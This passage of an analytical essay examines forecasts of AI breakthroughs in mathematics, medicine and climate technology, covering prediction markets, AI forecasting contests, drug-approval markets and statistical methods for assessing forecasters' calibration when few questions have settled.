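The problem concerns two similar formulas for turning an n × n grid of numbers into a single number. A computer can calculate the first, the determinant, using a number of additions and multiplications that grows like a fixed power of n. The new proofs show that this is impossible for the second, the permanent. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent takes at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) steps, for some positive constant c. This eventually exceeds any fixed power of n but is far below the roughly 2^n steps the best known method needs.

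Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) calls this the most important result of the year in its field. So part of the jump in the P versus NP price was a reasonable response to direct evidence, and nobody can say how much of the jump came from the Riemann proof alone.

Mowshowitz called the rise an overreaction but had no strong opinion on the new price for 2028. Mowshowitz thought the 16% price for an answer before 2027 was too high with 37 days to go, and that the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 looked too low.

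The prices for the two nearest deadlines do fit together badly. Traders put the chance of an answer in the remaining 37 days of 2026 at 16%. At the same daily rate, the chance of an answer by the end of 2027 would be 85%, but the actual price was just over 50%. That price implies a chance of about 40% during 2027 if none comes in 2026. On average, traders were therefore treating an answer as more than three times as likely on each remaining day of 2026 as on a day in 2027.

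That would make sense if a laboratory already had a proof and was about to announce it. The suspicion was reasonable after two such surprises in three months, and McKenzie decided not to trade without a better "whisper network" than the typical buyer's. Excitement is at least as likely an explanation. On 23 November, people on social media were already predicting the collapse of bitcoin and bank encryption, and one airline captain said that "P = NP is next".

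The need to lock up money for 13 months can't have kept the price of Yes above 50 cents. A sceptic who put the chance at 20% and could earn 5% a year elsewhere would have bought No whenever Yes cost more than about 24 cents. At 50 cents, that sceptic would have expected to gain 60% over the 13 months. Either few sceptics were left, or they worried that the buyers might know more than they did.

In the earlier example, even someone certain that AI was strong enough would have given a particular problem a 43% chance over those 13 months. To justify a price above 50%, they would need a further reason, such as a belief that P versus NP is easier for AI than a typical Millennium problem. The VP ≠ VNP proofs are some evidence for this, but solving that preliminary problem after almost 50 years doesn't guarantee that P versus NP will be solved within a year. The contract runs until the end of 2027,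 so 50% may still turn out to be a better estimate than 5%.

### AI systems as forecasters

Claude gave the lowest forecast on record for the Riemann hypothesis, a 0.05% chance that it would be solved within a 40-day window. That is about 0.5% a year, close to the 0.6% a year implied by 167 years of human failure to solve it. The historical rate would give 0.065% over 40 days. Whatever reasoning Claude gave, its forecast made no allowance for AI having improved the odds.

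The forecast was one answer in one conversation, so it is weak evidence about how the model usually forecasts. But it is strange compared with the scores AI systems were getting on ordinary questions that year.

Metaculus runs a regular contest between a team of the ten best forecasting bots and a team of ten professional forecasters. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals won:

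| Season | Bots' average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

For spring 2026, Metaculus gives a 95% range of −4.87 to 2.37 for the gap between bots and professionals, so the bots may have been slightly ahead. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a smaller gap for summer that is far from statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the best ten bots.

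ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, produced a similar result in July. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. This comparison is less direct than the one on Metaculus because the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them.

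The length of the horizon can't explain Claude's failure, because its 40-day window was as short as those in these contests. The spring contest on Metaculus began on 7 January, and its questions all concerned events that would resolve between January and May 2026. The Riemann question was unusual because nothing like it had happened before, and a contest made up mostly of ordinary events gives little practice with such questions.

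Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* makes the same distinction between routine questions and what it calls "truly weird events", and notes that AI experts have previously beaten superforecasters at predicting the course of AI. It also describes a forecast that judged future progress by the record of human research. Its author asked a system built by the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The system answered 7%, citing 50 years of failed vaccine research, and said that the goal was extraordinarily hard "without transformative AI acceleration". With the deadline 14 years away, the answer depends heavily on whether AI speeds up research.

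A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. This agreement is reassuring only if the three forecasts were independent, and they may all have started from the same history. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises a related problem with the claims of parity. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with market prices, so the model may have done little more than copy them. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and has a commercial reason to be critical, but the objection is serious. A system that copies the crowd would have repeated the crowd's forecast of 2035 for the Riemann hypothesis.

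AI forecasters could still fix some of the smaller problems. The forecast about colds took five minutes and cost $8, so a site could refresh a neglected question every week for about $400 a year. Bots can also search hundreds of small markets for mistakes that no professional would bother with. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and said most of the easy money there was now gone. If such systems spread to contracts on mathematics, contradictory prices and neglected forecasts should become rarer, even if the bots predict the next breakthrough no better than everyone else.

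## Are forecasts of AI in medicine and laboratory science wrong in the same direction?

Forecasters expected AI's mathematical breakthroughs later than they happened, but in most of their clear errors about medicine, they expected progress too soon. Some predicted that AI would produce approved drugs or make radiologists redundant by dates that have now passed, and neither has happened.

How quickly results can be checked might explain the difference. Mathematicians confirmed the Riemann proof within a day, and an AI system that can check its own work can try thousands of ideas and discard the bad ones. A new drug has to be tested in people. OpenAI puts the median time for clinical development at 8.3 years, and only 7.9% of drugs that enter trials are approved. If this explanation is right, forecasts should be too pessimistic where checking is fast and too optimistic where the speed of progress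 depends on trials, construction or regulators.

### Protein structure

A protein is a chain that folds into a particular shape, and biologists spent about 50 years trying to predict that shape from its sequence of amino acids. A contest called CASP tests their methods every two years on structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published, so the organisers can score the entries quickly.

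After DeepMind's first AlphaFold system did well at the 2018 CASP protein-structure contest, the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi predicted that the field would get the overall shape of most proteins right by about 2022, with a median score between 70 and 90 out of 100. AlQuraishi expected scores above 90, with all the details correct, only in the late 2020s. AlphaFold 2 reached a median of 92.4 in 2020, according to AlQuraishi's *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). Even after hearing that DeepMind was about to declare the problem solved, AlQuraishi had guessed a median of only about 80.

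AlQuraishi's 2018 forecast was roughly right for every group except DeepMind. He expected a typical error of 4 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) by 2022, and the second-best group in 2020 was about on course for that. The typical error of DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 was 1.6 ångströms. A sensible extrapolation of the field's progress failed because one laboratory found a much better method, as happened with the MATH benchmark two years later.

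DeepMind's announcement (2020) included a remark that the advance came decades before many people in the field would have predicted. AlQuraishi was off by less than a decade. However, his late-2020s date is weaker evidence than the forecast for 2022 because he wrote it down only after the result.

Forecasters then made the opposite mistake. On Metaculus' *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021), which covered the 2022 contest, 127 forecasters gave DeepMind's parent company a 90% chance. The question resolved No because DeepMind hadn't entered. The forecast has a poor log score of −2.30, although the error was about a company's plans rather than what AI could do.

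Traders were too cautious about a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold. In September 2024, traders on Manifold's *Will the creators of any iteration of AlphaFold win a Nobel Prize* put the chance of a win before 2030 at 43%. That is about 9% a year if the chance was the same in each of the six remaining rounds of prizes. The next month, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the chemistry prize, less than four years after AlphaFold 2's result.

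### The first approved drug

By October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest candidate is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Takeda has tested in nearly 3,000 patients. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that a decision is due in mid-March 2027. In a direct comparison, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients after 16 weeks, against 14% for a rival pill.

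Approval of zasocitinib might not settle who produced the first AI drug. Nimbus discovered it by combining machine learning with physics-based simulation, and there is no agreed standard for how much AI must contribute to a drug's discovery for it to count as an AI drug.

Manifold's market *Will an AI-designed drug get FDA approval by the end of 2025?* stood at 30% in January 2025, fell to 14% in July and was still at 9% in mid-December. The 30% was probably already too high in January, because the FDA takes about ten months to review an application. A company would have needed to apply by about March to get approval by December, and even zasocitinib's review began only in 2026.

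December's price of 9% is harder to defend. If traders put the chance of an approval at 30% in January and thought it equally likely to come at any time, their estimate should have fallen to about 16% in July and 1.5% with two weeks left. Reluctance to lock up money can't explain the gap, since anyone who bought No at 91 mana stood to gain almost 10% in two weeks. Neglect is a more likely reason, as Manifold's market had only 36 people.

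Most AI drugs have a long way to go. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, describes several setbacks, including a treatment for the nerve disease ALS from Verge Genomics that didn't get past an early trial. The Boston Consulting Group's figures, relayed by ProMarket, are more encouraging about safety than about whether the drugs work:

| Stage | AI-designed drugs | Historical norm |
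|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 (mainly safety) | 80–90% succeed | About 50% |
| Phase 2 (first real test of benefit) | About 40% | About 40% |
| Whole path to market | 9–18% | 5–10% |

The last row assumes that AI-designed drugs will do as well as others in Phase 3, the large final trials. Even if they do, the improvement may be overstated. The AIAIAI.FYI tracker cites an FDA figure that puts the Phase 1 success rate for all drugs at about 70%, not 50%. From that baseline, a success rate of 85% would raise the overall chance of approval by only about a fifth instead of nearly doubling it.

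Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) counted 75 AI drugs or vaccines that had entered trials by September 2025. At the consultants' success rates, 7 to 14 of them would eventually reach the market. At least one approval was therefore very likely, but its timing was hard to predict.

### Two more drug markets

Traders on some unresolved questions still seem to expect trials to go remarkably fast. In December 2025, traders on Manifold's *The FDA will approve an AI developed cure* put the chance of approval before 2030 at 55%. The rules set a low bar for AI's role, but the treatment must completely cure more than half of patients with a previously incurable illness that affects at least a million people.

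With four years left and a median development time of more than eight, the cure would almost certainly have to be in trials already. Most drugs in trials fail, and few of those that succeed are cures. Again, the cost of waiting for a payout doesn't adequately explain the market's price. A trader who put the chance at 5% and could earn 5% a year elsewhere would buy No whenever Yes cost more than about 22 cents on the dollar.

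Another market, Manifold's *How many AI-generated drugs will be approved by the FDA*, counts approvals through the end of 2030 and showed an estimate of 16. That is more than the 7 to 14 approvals one would expect from the 75 candidates even with no deadline, even though this market excludes drugs for which AI only identified the biological target.

But traders underestimated AI at an earlier stage of drug development. In Manifold's market *Will a drug designed with significant contribution from an AlphaFold-like system*, they bet on whether such a drug would pass Phase 1 by the end of 2025. The price was 19% in April. In September, Generate:Biomedicines announced encouraging early results for its asthma antibody GB-0895, and then moved it directly to Phase 3. The price reached 68%, and the market resolved Yes on 15 December.

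The traders who bet on No had a reasonable complaint, because the rules required the trial's last day to fall by the end of 2025, and one trader pointed out that this trial runs until May 2027. The person who resolved the question acknowledged that the drug hadn't technically passed Phase 1 but considered the condition at least 90% satisfied. On a stricter reading of the rules, 19% was a good forecast.

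### Drug sales in 2040

The most detailed long-range forecasts about AI-discovered drugs come from the expert panel LEAP. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts estimated in August and September 2025 what share of sales of recently approved US drugs would come from those discovered by AI. The median forecast was 1.6% for 2027, 5% for 2030 and 25% for 2040.

The experts disagreed enormously about 2040. The top quarter expected at least 50% of sales to come from AI-discovered drugs, and the bottom quarter expected 10% or less. Respondents also gave a range for their own uncertainty, with a one-in-four chance that the result would fall below it and a one-in-four chance that it would fall above. Murphy and colleagues report these medians for 2040:

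| Group | Lower end | Middle | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 10% | 25% | 43% |
| Superforecasters | 21% | 45% | 80% |
| Public | 10% | 15% | 23% |

Superforecasters were more optimistic than the experts here, which is unusual on questions about AI. The public gave the narrowest range, although there is little reason to think they know the most about drug development.

A rough calculation makes the disagreement easier to understand, because none of the growth rates it gives is absurd. A drug approved in 2039 will probably enter trials around 2031. One respondent estimated that AI had discovered 9% of the drugs entering trials in 2025. If sales are proportional to the number of drugs, a 10% share of sales in 2040 requires almost no growth in AI's share of drugs entering trials after 2025. A 25% share requires growth of about 19% a year until 2031, and a 50% share requires about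 33% a year.

The share of drug sales may not match the share of new drugs, because one blockbuster can outsell dozens of others. The definition also leaves a lot of room for disagreement. A drug counts if its developers made significant use of AI in ways that probably wouldn't have happened without AI capabilities from after 2022. If every company uses such tools by the 2030s, the share could approach 100% even if AI hasn't made drugs better.

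The result for 2027 will probably be zero. The question counts drugs that the FDA approved the year before, in 2026, so zasocitinib would come too late even if it met the definition. It probably doesn't meet the definition, because a drug that had finished large trials by 2026 must have been designed years earlier. If the result is zero, the median expert's forecast of 1.6% was slightly too high, but no forecast could have been too low, because a share of sales can't be negative.

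### Radiologists and other bold predictions

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that "people should stop training radiologists now" and that it was "completely obvious" deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the prediction as a miss. The number of US radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, and researchers still expect a shortage.

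These figures are a better test of Hinton's advice about careers than of the claim about deep learning. Software could read scans more accurately than radiologists without replacing them, because hospitals would still have to adopt it and radiologists do other work. But the advice depended on software replacing radiologists within a few years, and anyone who followed it in 2016 would have made the shortage worse.

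Of the five predictions that AI Forecast Ledger has settled, four were too optimistic. The other three misses concern software and general intelligence, such as the prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The only correct prediction was of an Olympiad gold medal. This is weak evidence about forecasters in general, because the site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, which cautious people rarely make.

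Drug companies and their investors have had a similar disappointment. Fortune reports that more than $18 billion has gone into over 200 biotechnology companies that promised to speed up development with AI. One of the best known, Recursion, shelved three drug candidates in May 2025 to cut costs and had brought none to market. In 2021, venture capitalists made more than 40 investments in AI drug companies, worth about $1.8 billion. In 2025, they had made fewer than 20 by September, worth about half as much. However, an investment doesn't state the probability that a drug will arrive by a given date, and an investor can profit from a company whose first drug arrives late.

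Many promises also lack a deadline. Murphy and colleagues quote Hassabis as saying that "one day maybe we can cure all disease with the help of AI", which no evidence could refute. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Approval for AI-Designed Drugs Probably Isn’t That Far Away* (2026) also gives no date in its headline, though an approval in March 2027 would make the prediction look reasonable.

### Hydrogen and carbon capture

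The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a comparison with physical technology. The superforecasters who gave Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance also made forecasts about clean energy in 2022, and the Forecasting Research Institute has compared them with results for 2024:

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
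| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Hydrogen cost 67% more than the superforecasters expected and more than twice what the experts expected. The superforecasters overestimated carbon capture by a factor of 32, and the experts by a factor of 60.

These errors make it hard to argue that the superforecasters underestimated AI because they are cautious about all technology. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Expertise in a field may simply make people more hopeful about it.

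Someone with a better design for a carbon-capture plant still has to raise money, get permits and build it, and two years is very little time for that. An AI laboratory with a better training method can get a new score on a mathematics test within months.

### New materials and autonomous discovery

Forecasts about materials mostly concern how many researchers will use AI, not what they will discover with it. The median LEAP expert expected 30% of materials science papers to be "AI-engaged" by 2030, up from about 3% in 2022, and half the experts answered between 15% and 60%. The median for physics was 25%.

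A paper counts if its abstract contains at least one keyword related to AI. Researchers could use AI to discover a room-temperature superconductor and barely change the figure. The figure could also rise without any new discoveries if more abstracts used those keywords. Some respondents also expected AI to become so ordinary that abstracts would stop mentioning it. These forecasts therefore can't show whether people expect new materials too early or too late.

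The average LEAP expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI independently develops new cures for cancer. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, AI in this scenario also writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and outcompetes every human software engineer, so the 23% can't be read as the probability of the cancer cures alone. Because trials take so long, a cure developed from now on would probably still be unproven in 2030.

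In March 2025, Anthropic made the bolder forecast that by 2027 AI would match the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology and mathematics. The part about mathematics looks far more reasonable after the Riemann proof, but the part about biology is harder to judge because even a brilliant hypothesis has to be tested by experiment.

### Does the speed of checking explain the errors?

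Eight of these forecasts have a known outcome. Five fit the hypothesis and three don't:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | What sets the pace | Error | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed protein structures | Late 2020s (view from 2018) | 2020 | Quick scoring | Too pessimistic | Yes |
| Alphabet wins the 2022 protein contest | 90% (asked in 2021) | No | Quick scoring | Too optimistic | No |
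| AlphaFold's creators win a Nobel before 2030 | 43% (2024) | Won in 2024 | Prize committee | Too pessimistic | No |
| FDA approves an AI-designed drug by the end of 2025 | 30% (January 2025) | No | Trials and regulator | Too optimistic | Yes |
| AI-designed drug passes Phase 1 by the end of 2025 | 19% (April 2025) | Yes, disputed | Trials | Too pessimistic | No |
| AI makes radiologists unnecessary | By 2021 (2016) | No | Hospitals | Too optimistic | Yes |
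| Cost of green hydrogen in 2024 | $3.50–$4.50 (2022) | $7.50 | Construction | Too optimistic | Yes |
| Carbon captured from the air in 2024 | 0.32–0.60 million tonnes (2022) | 0.01 | Construction | Too optimistic | Yes |

Five of the eight cases fit, which is weak support. If each case were a coin toss, five or more would fit 36% of the time. The two climate forecasts came from the same people and had nothing to do with AI, and without them only three of six cases fit.

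Both the exceptions and the cases that fit the pattern have weaknesses as evidence. DeepMind didn't enter the 2022 contest, and a stricter judge would have resolved the Phase 1 market as No. The Nobel Prize is the hardest exception to discount, because a slow institution moved faster than traders expected. As for the cases that fit, an event with a 30% chance usually doesn't happen, so one missed approval doesn't prove that the price was too high.

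Several cases in mathematics also fit the hypothesis, including Olympiad gold and the Millennium problems, but the hypothesis came from them, so they aren't independent evidence for it. Forecasters also aren't always too pessimistic when results can be checked quickly. They overestimated progress on the programming benchmark SWE-bench in 2025.

LEAP provides the fairest comparison because the same panel answered questions about mathematics and drugs in the same few weeks of 2025. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, and it solved two in 2026. The panel's median forecast for AI drugs was a small share of sales in 2027, but the actual share will probably be zero. Differences between groups of forecasters can't explain this contrast, although it is only one pair of questions.

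A more plausible version of the hypothesis is that people underestimate both what AI can do and how much has to happen afterwards. The first error matters more in forecasts about a proof or a protein structure, and the second in forecasts about an approved drug. This would also explain the Phase 1 result, since a short safety trial adds relatively little time after a molecule is designed, but it still doesn't explain the Nobel Prize.

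Forecasters do seem to consider the later steps. In June and July 2026, LEAP asked about deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, which killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a median forecast of 500,000 deaths in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly and 1.65 million if it progresses slowly. Many respondents doubted that AI-discovered treatments would greatly reduce deaths in the near term, because poverty and inadequate health systems keep patients from getting treatment.

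## How can calibration be measured when few questions have settled?

Most long-range questions about AI and science have deadlines that are years away, and those that have already settled are a biased sample. A question such as "will AI do this before 2035?" can resolve Yes on any day before the deadline, but it can resolve No only when the deadline passes. Forecasters can therefore look far too pessimistic even if their probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

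### The questions that settle first

Suppose forecasters give each of 100 events a 30% chance of happening within ten years. They are perfectly calibrated, and the hazard is constant at about 3.5% a year. On average, the record would develop like this:

| Time since the forecasts | Settled Yes | Settled No | Yes as a share of settled questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 7 | 0 | 100% |
| 5 years | 16 | 0 | 100% |
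| 9 years | 27 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 years | 30 | 70 | 30% |

After two years, all seven settled questions have resolved Yes, although the forecasters gave each only a 30% chance. Those seven alone would suggest that the forecasts were far too low. The other 93 questions are censored, meaning their outcomes are unknown because their deadlines haven't passed.

*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) gives the example of the 30-year earthquake forecasts for California that the US Geological Survey published in 2008. In 2019, earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, where the survey had put the chance of one above 6.7 at less than 10%. The places that have had no such earthquake still have until 2038, so this apparent miss doesn't yet show that the forecasts were poorly calibrated.

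Lehmann also simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew every probability exactly. The forecasts still seemed too low at every check before the final deadline. The same distortion appeared in 2,018 settled yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Only 35 of them had deadlines after the day Lehmann collected the data, but including them raised the frequency of Yes by 1.47 percentage points for a given forecast. Metaculus corrects for this in its public track record. The distortion would be much larger in a collection of questions about AI breakthroughs, where distant deadlines are common.

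Lehmann's remedy is to drop every question whose deadline has not passed, even if it has already resolved. This removes the bias but, for now, also most of the interesting evidence. Among the forecasts about AI and the Millennium problems, it leaves little more than those with 2025 deadlines, where low probabilities proved right. It drops the forecasts for 2027 and 2030 that look bad after the two proofs. The forecasts of Olympiad gold by 2025 can stay, because that deadline has passed.

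Censoring also affects who looks skilled today. Someone who gives breakthroughs high probabilities gets a good score as soon as one happens, while a sceptic has to wait for the deadline. Lehmann warns that forecasters who care most about their near-term scores may therefore exaggerate the chance of an early event. Choosing a better sample afterwards wouldn't remove this bias, because it would be in the forecasts themselves.

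### Counting what should have happened by now

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they test a model of cancer risk, because most of the people they follow are still healthy when the study ends. Brentnall and Cuzick (2019), in *Risk models for breast cancer and their validation*, compare the number of cases observed so far (O) with the number the model predicted for the same period (E). If O/E is 1, the model is right on average.

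In the example of the 100 questions, the chance that any one event happens within two years is 1 − 0.7^(2/10) = 6.9%, so E, the expected number of events, is 6.9. The observed number is 7, so the ratio is very close to 1. The forecasters appear well calibrated by this measure, even though they appeared badly calibrated on the settled questions alone.

The calculation has to include questions that are still open. Brentnall and Cuzick criticise studies that count every cancer case but leave out healthy people whose follow-up ended early, because this makes the expected number of cases (E) too small. Scoring only the settled questions is the same mistake. *How to evaluate the calibration of a disease risk prediction tool* (Viallon, Bénichou and colleagues, 2007) compares four ways of handling incomplete follow-up and finds that two of the most common are generally biased.

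A less obvious mistake is to add up each person's predicted probability of the event only up to the day it happened to them. Brentnall and Cuzick imagine following a group of babies for 200 years. All of them die, but this method would make even a perfect model appear to predict too few deaths. They recommend adding up hazards instead, for as long as each person remains at risk. With a 30% chance over ten years, the hazard accumulates at −ln(0.7)/10, or about 0.0357 a year. A question still open after two years adds 0.071 to E, and one that settled after a year adds 0.036. The total for the 100 questions is again about 6.9.

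Dillon, in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, shows how much the open questions can matter. Of 41 Metaculus questions about when something would happen in AI, seven had settled, and six of those had settled earlier than forecast. That suggests forecasters were too pessimistic. Dillon then checked how many of the 41 the forecasters had expected to settle by that time:

| Forecast chance of settling by then | Questions | Settled |
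|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 30 | 3 |
| 25–50% | 4 | 1 |
| 50–75% | 2 | 1 |
| At least 75% | 5 | 2 |

The midpoints of the bands implied about 11 events, but only seven happened. If anything, the forecasters expected progress too soon. The evidence is weak because the bands are so wide that the implied number could be anywhere from about 6 to 16. Dillon also thought one of the open questions should perhaps have settled already.

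Even 100 independent questions provide little evidence about calibration after two years. If seven events were expected and seven occurred, the usual 95% range for the count would run from 2.8 to 14.4, so the ratio of observed to expected events (O/E) could be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.1. Forecasters whose probabilities were half or twice what they should have been could produce the same record.

The result also depends on when the forecasters expected the events. If they thought AI would keep improving, they may have expected the hazard to start near zero and rise steadily. In that case, a 30% chance over ten years implies only 1.4 events in the first two years, and seven would be five times as many as they forecast. A forecast for a single deadline is consistent with either a rising or a constant hazard. Lehmann therefore recommends asking for a probability for each year, which a deadline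 ladder provides.

A good overall ratio can also hide errors that cancel out. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) describes O/E as a global summary to use alongside plots that compare forecasts with outcomes at each level of risk. Forecasters who underestimated AI in mathematics and overestimated it in medicine could still get a ratio of 1.

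### Many results with one cause

In November 2025, the Metaculus median for the next solution of a Millennium problem was September 2031. Assuming a constant rate of solutions, this implies an expected 0.12 over the following year, and there were two. If the solutions were independent, the chance of at least two was about 0.7%, which would be strong evidence that the forecast date was too late. But the same advance in AI may have made both possible. In the extreme case where one solution guaranteed the other, the chance of getting both was about 11%, which would be much weaker evidence.

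Most real cases lie between these extremes. If outcomes have an average correlation of c, then n questions carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent ones. The formula comes from the variance of an average. For n independent outcomes, that variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but correlation multiplies it by 1 + (n − 1)c. The loss is severe even at modest correlations:

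| Number of questions | Worth at c = 0.1 | Worth at c = 0.3 | Worth at c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

If every pair of questions has a correlation of 0.5, twenty questions give less evidence about calibration than two independent ones would, and so does any larger number.

Nobody has measured c for results in AI, but examples can show what different values mean. If two events each have a 10% chance and a correlation of 0.5, learning that one has happened raises the chance of the other to 55%. In the earlier example, the forecaster's 10% chance that AI was already strong enough to solve Millennium problems quickly implies a correlation of about 0.24 between any two problems in the same year. The six open problems would then give less evidence about calibration than three independent questions.

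Counting the surprises among the mathematics results of 2025 and 2026 therefore overstates the evidence. The four AI results that Persuasion Tournament forecasters underestimated provide as much evidence as 1.6 independent results if their correlation is 0.5. Aaronson counted 372 major results in OpenAI's October release. If someone had forecast each one, the forecasts would provide about as much evidence as ten independent tests at a correlation of 0.1, or two at 0.5.

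Adding forecasters doesn't make up for having few settled questions either. LEAP's 339 experts can show well what experts believed about the Millennium problems, but their question has one outcome, so it tests their calibration only once.

Correlation between questions can also make well-calibrated forecasters look too optimistic. Dillon examined 41 yes-or-no questions about whether a development in AI would occur by a certain date, usually within a few months. The forecasts implied that about 17.5 of the developments would occur, and 11 did. If the questions were independent, well-calibrated forecasts would have only a 2.5% chance of a result that low. But Dillon warned that progress in AI probably affects many questions at once. With an average correlation of 0.1, the gap would be about one standard deviation, which could easily happen by chance.

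A forecaster who gave too low a probability to the common cause was still wrong. Someone who thought AI had almost no chance of becoming a strong mathematician by 2026 made one large mistake, but because the outcomes are correlated, it would be wrong to count that mistake hundreds of times.

### What one surprise proves

If a sceptic gives an event a 3% chance, an optimist gives it 20%, and it happens, the event was 20/3 = 6.7 times as likely under the optimist's forecast as under the sceptic's. A reader who started out trusting both equally should now put the chance that the optimist was right at 87%, while one who started out trusting the sceptic ten times as much should put it at 40%.

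One event can therefore be a good reason to pay more attention to the optimist, but it doesn't show that the sceptic is miscalibrated. A well-calibrated forecaster who makes 20 independent forecasts of 3% has a 46% chance of seeing at least one of the events occur, a 12% chance of seeing two or more, and a 2% chance of seeing three or more. It would take about three to make a strong case against the sceptic. One event also doesn't show that the optimist's 20% was right, since the true chance could have been 80%.

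When nothing happens, the evidence favours the sceptic by a factor of only 0.97/0.80 = 1.2. About ten such failures would cancel one success. The years in which AI solved no Millennium problem were therefore weak evidence for the sceptics.

According to *The forecasting proficiency test*, it takes on the order of 100 questions to reliably tell accurate forecasters from lucky ones. Long-range forecasting has far fewer settled questions. At the time of its analysis, *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found only eight Metaculus questions, on any subject, not only AI, that could be scored on forecasts made five years before they resolved.

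Forecasts of ranges can be tested sooner than forecasts of rare events. If forecasters give a range that should contain the result half the time, a few questions are enough to reveal serious overconfidence. Dillon looked at 16 settled numerical questions about AI. Only two results fell inside the forecasters' middle 50% range, when about eight should have. If the questions were independent, well-calibrated forecasters would have about a 0.2% chance of getting two or fewer. Half the results showed faster or less safe progress than forecast and half showed slower or safer progress, so the forecasters were overconfident but not clearly optimistic or pessimistic.

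### Which questions people write and remember

Even if every outcome were known, the record would be misleading if people chose the questions badly. Users of prediction sites tend to ask about dramatic events, most of which don't happen. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* found that only about 36% of Manifold's questions resolved Yes, and that three days after a question opened, prices were too high at every level. Censoring is unlikely to explain this, because it tends to make prices look too low.

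Questions that researchers write after the outcomes are known have the opposite problem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) examines tests in which an AI system "predicts" events that happened after its training data ended. Researchers often generate the questions from news reports, which cover events that occurred and rarely mention mundane things that didn't happen. A question set built from the mathematics news of autumn 2026 would be full of breakthroughs, and even a well-calibrated forecaster would seem too pessimistic.

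The date on which researchers collect the questions can also reveal answers. If every question in a set had resolved by August 2024, and one asks whether something will happen before 2030, its answer must be Yes, because it could not have resolved No until 2030. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* found that at least 10% of the questions in one such set were trivial to answer for anyone who knew when they had resolved.

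Careful wording removes only part of the problem. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) prompts a language model to write questions from news articles without hinting at when it wrote them. This wording hides the date from the forecaster, but each question still exists only because something made the news.

People are also more likely to remember questions with surprising results. Suppose a tournament has 38 independent questions, and forecasters give a 5% chance on each to a result that would embarrass them. Even if they are perfectly calibrated, there is an 86% chance of at least one such result, and it will probably get most of the attention. People now quote the forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis because the proof was a shock, while few remember the low forecasts for 2025 that were right.

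The best protection against selecting questions by their answers is to fix the list before anyone knows the answers and then report every result. The AI Digest survey did this for 2025. The list may still be unrepresentative, but nobody can add a question because its answer was surprising.

### Checking whether forecasts fit together

Some errors are visible before any outcome is known. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 40% chance before 2030 and a 30% chance before 2032. Those numbers contradict each other, and replacing both with 35% improves the total Brier score in every possible case:

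| When the event happens | Total score at 40% and 30% | Total score at 35% and 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 0.850 | 0.845 |
| In 2030 or 2031 | 0.650 | 0.545 |
| Later or never | 0.250 | 0.245 |

This test is easy to run, and several of the deadline ladders on AI and mathematics failed it or came close. Failure proves that at least one forecast in the ladder is wrong, but the test mainly detects neglect. It can't establish that forecasts are well calibrated, because consistent forecasts may all be wrong. For example, a forecaster who answers 1%, 2% and 3% for three successive deadlines passes, and so does one who answers 30%, 50% and 70%, although they can't both be well calibrated.

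### Checking how forecasts change

Another test uses how a forecast changes over time. If forecasters expect next month's evidence to raise their estimate by some amount on average, they should raise it by that amount today. So a rational forecast should equal the average of its possible future values, weighted by their probability.

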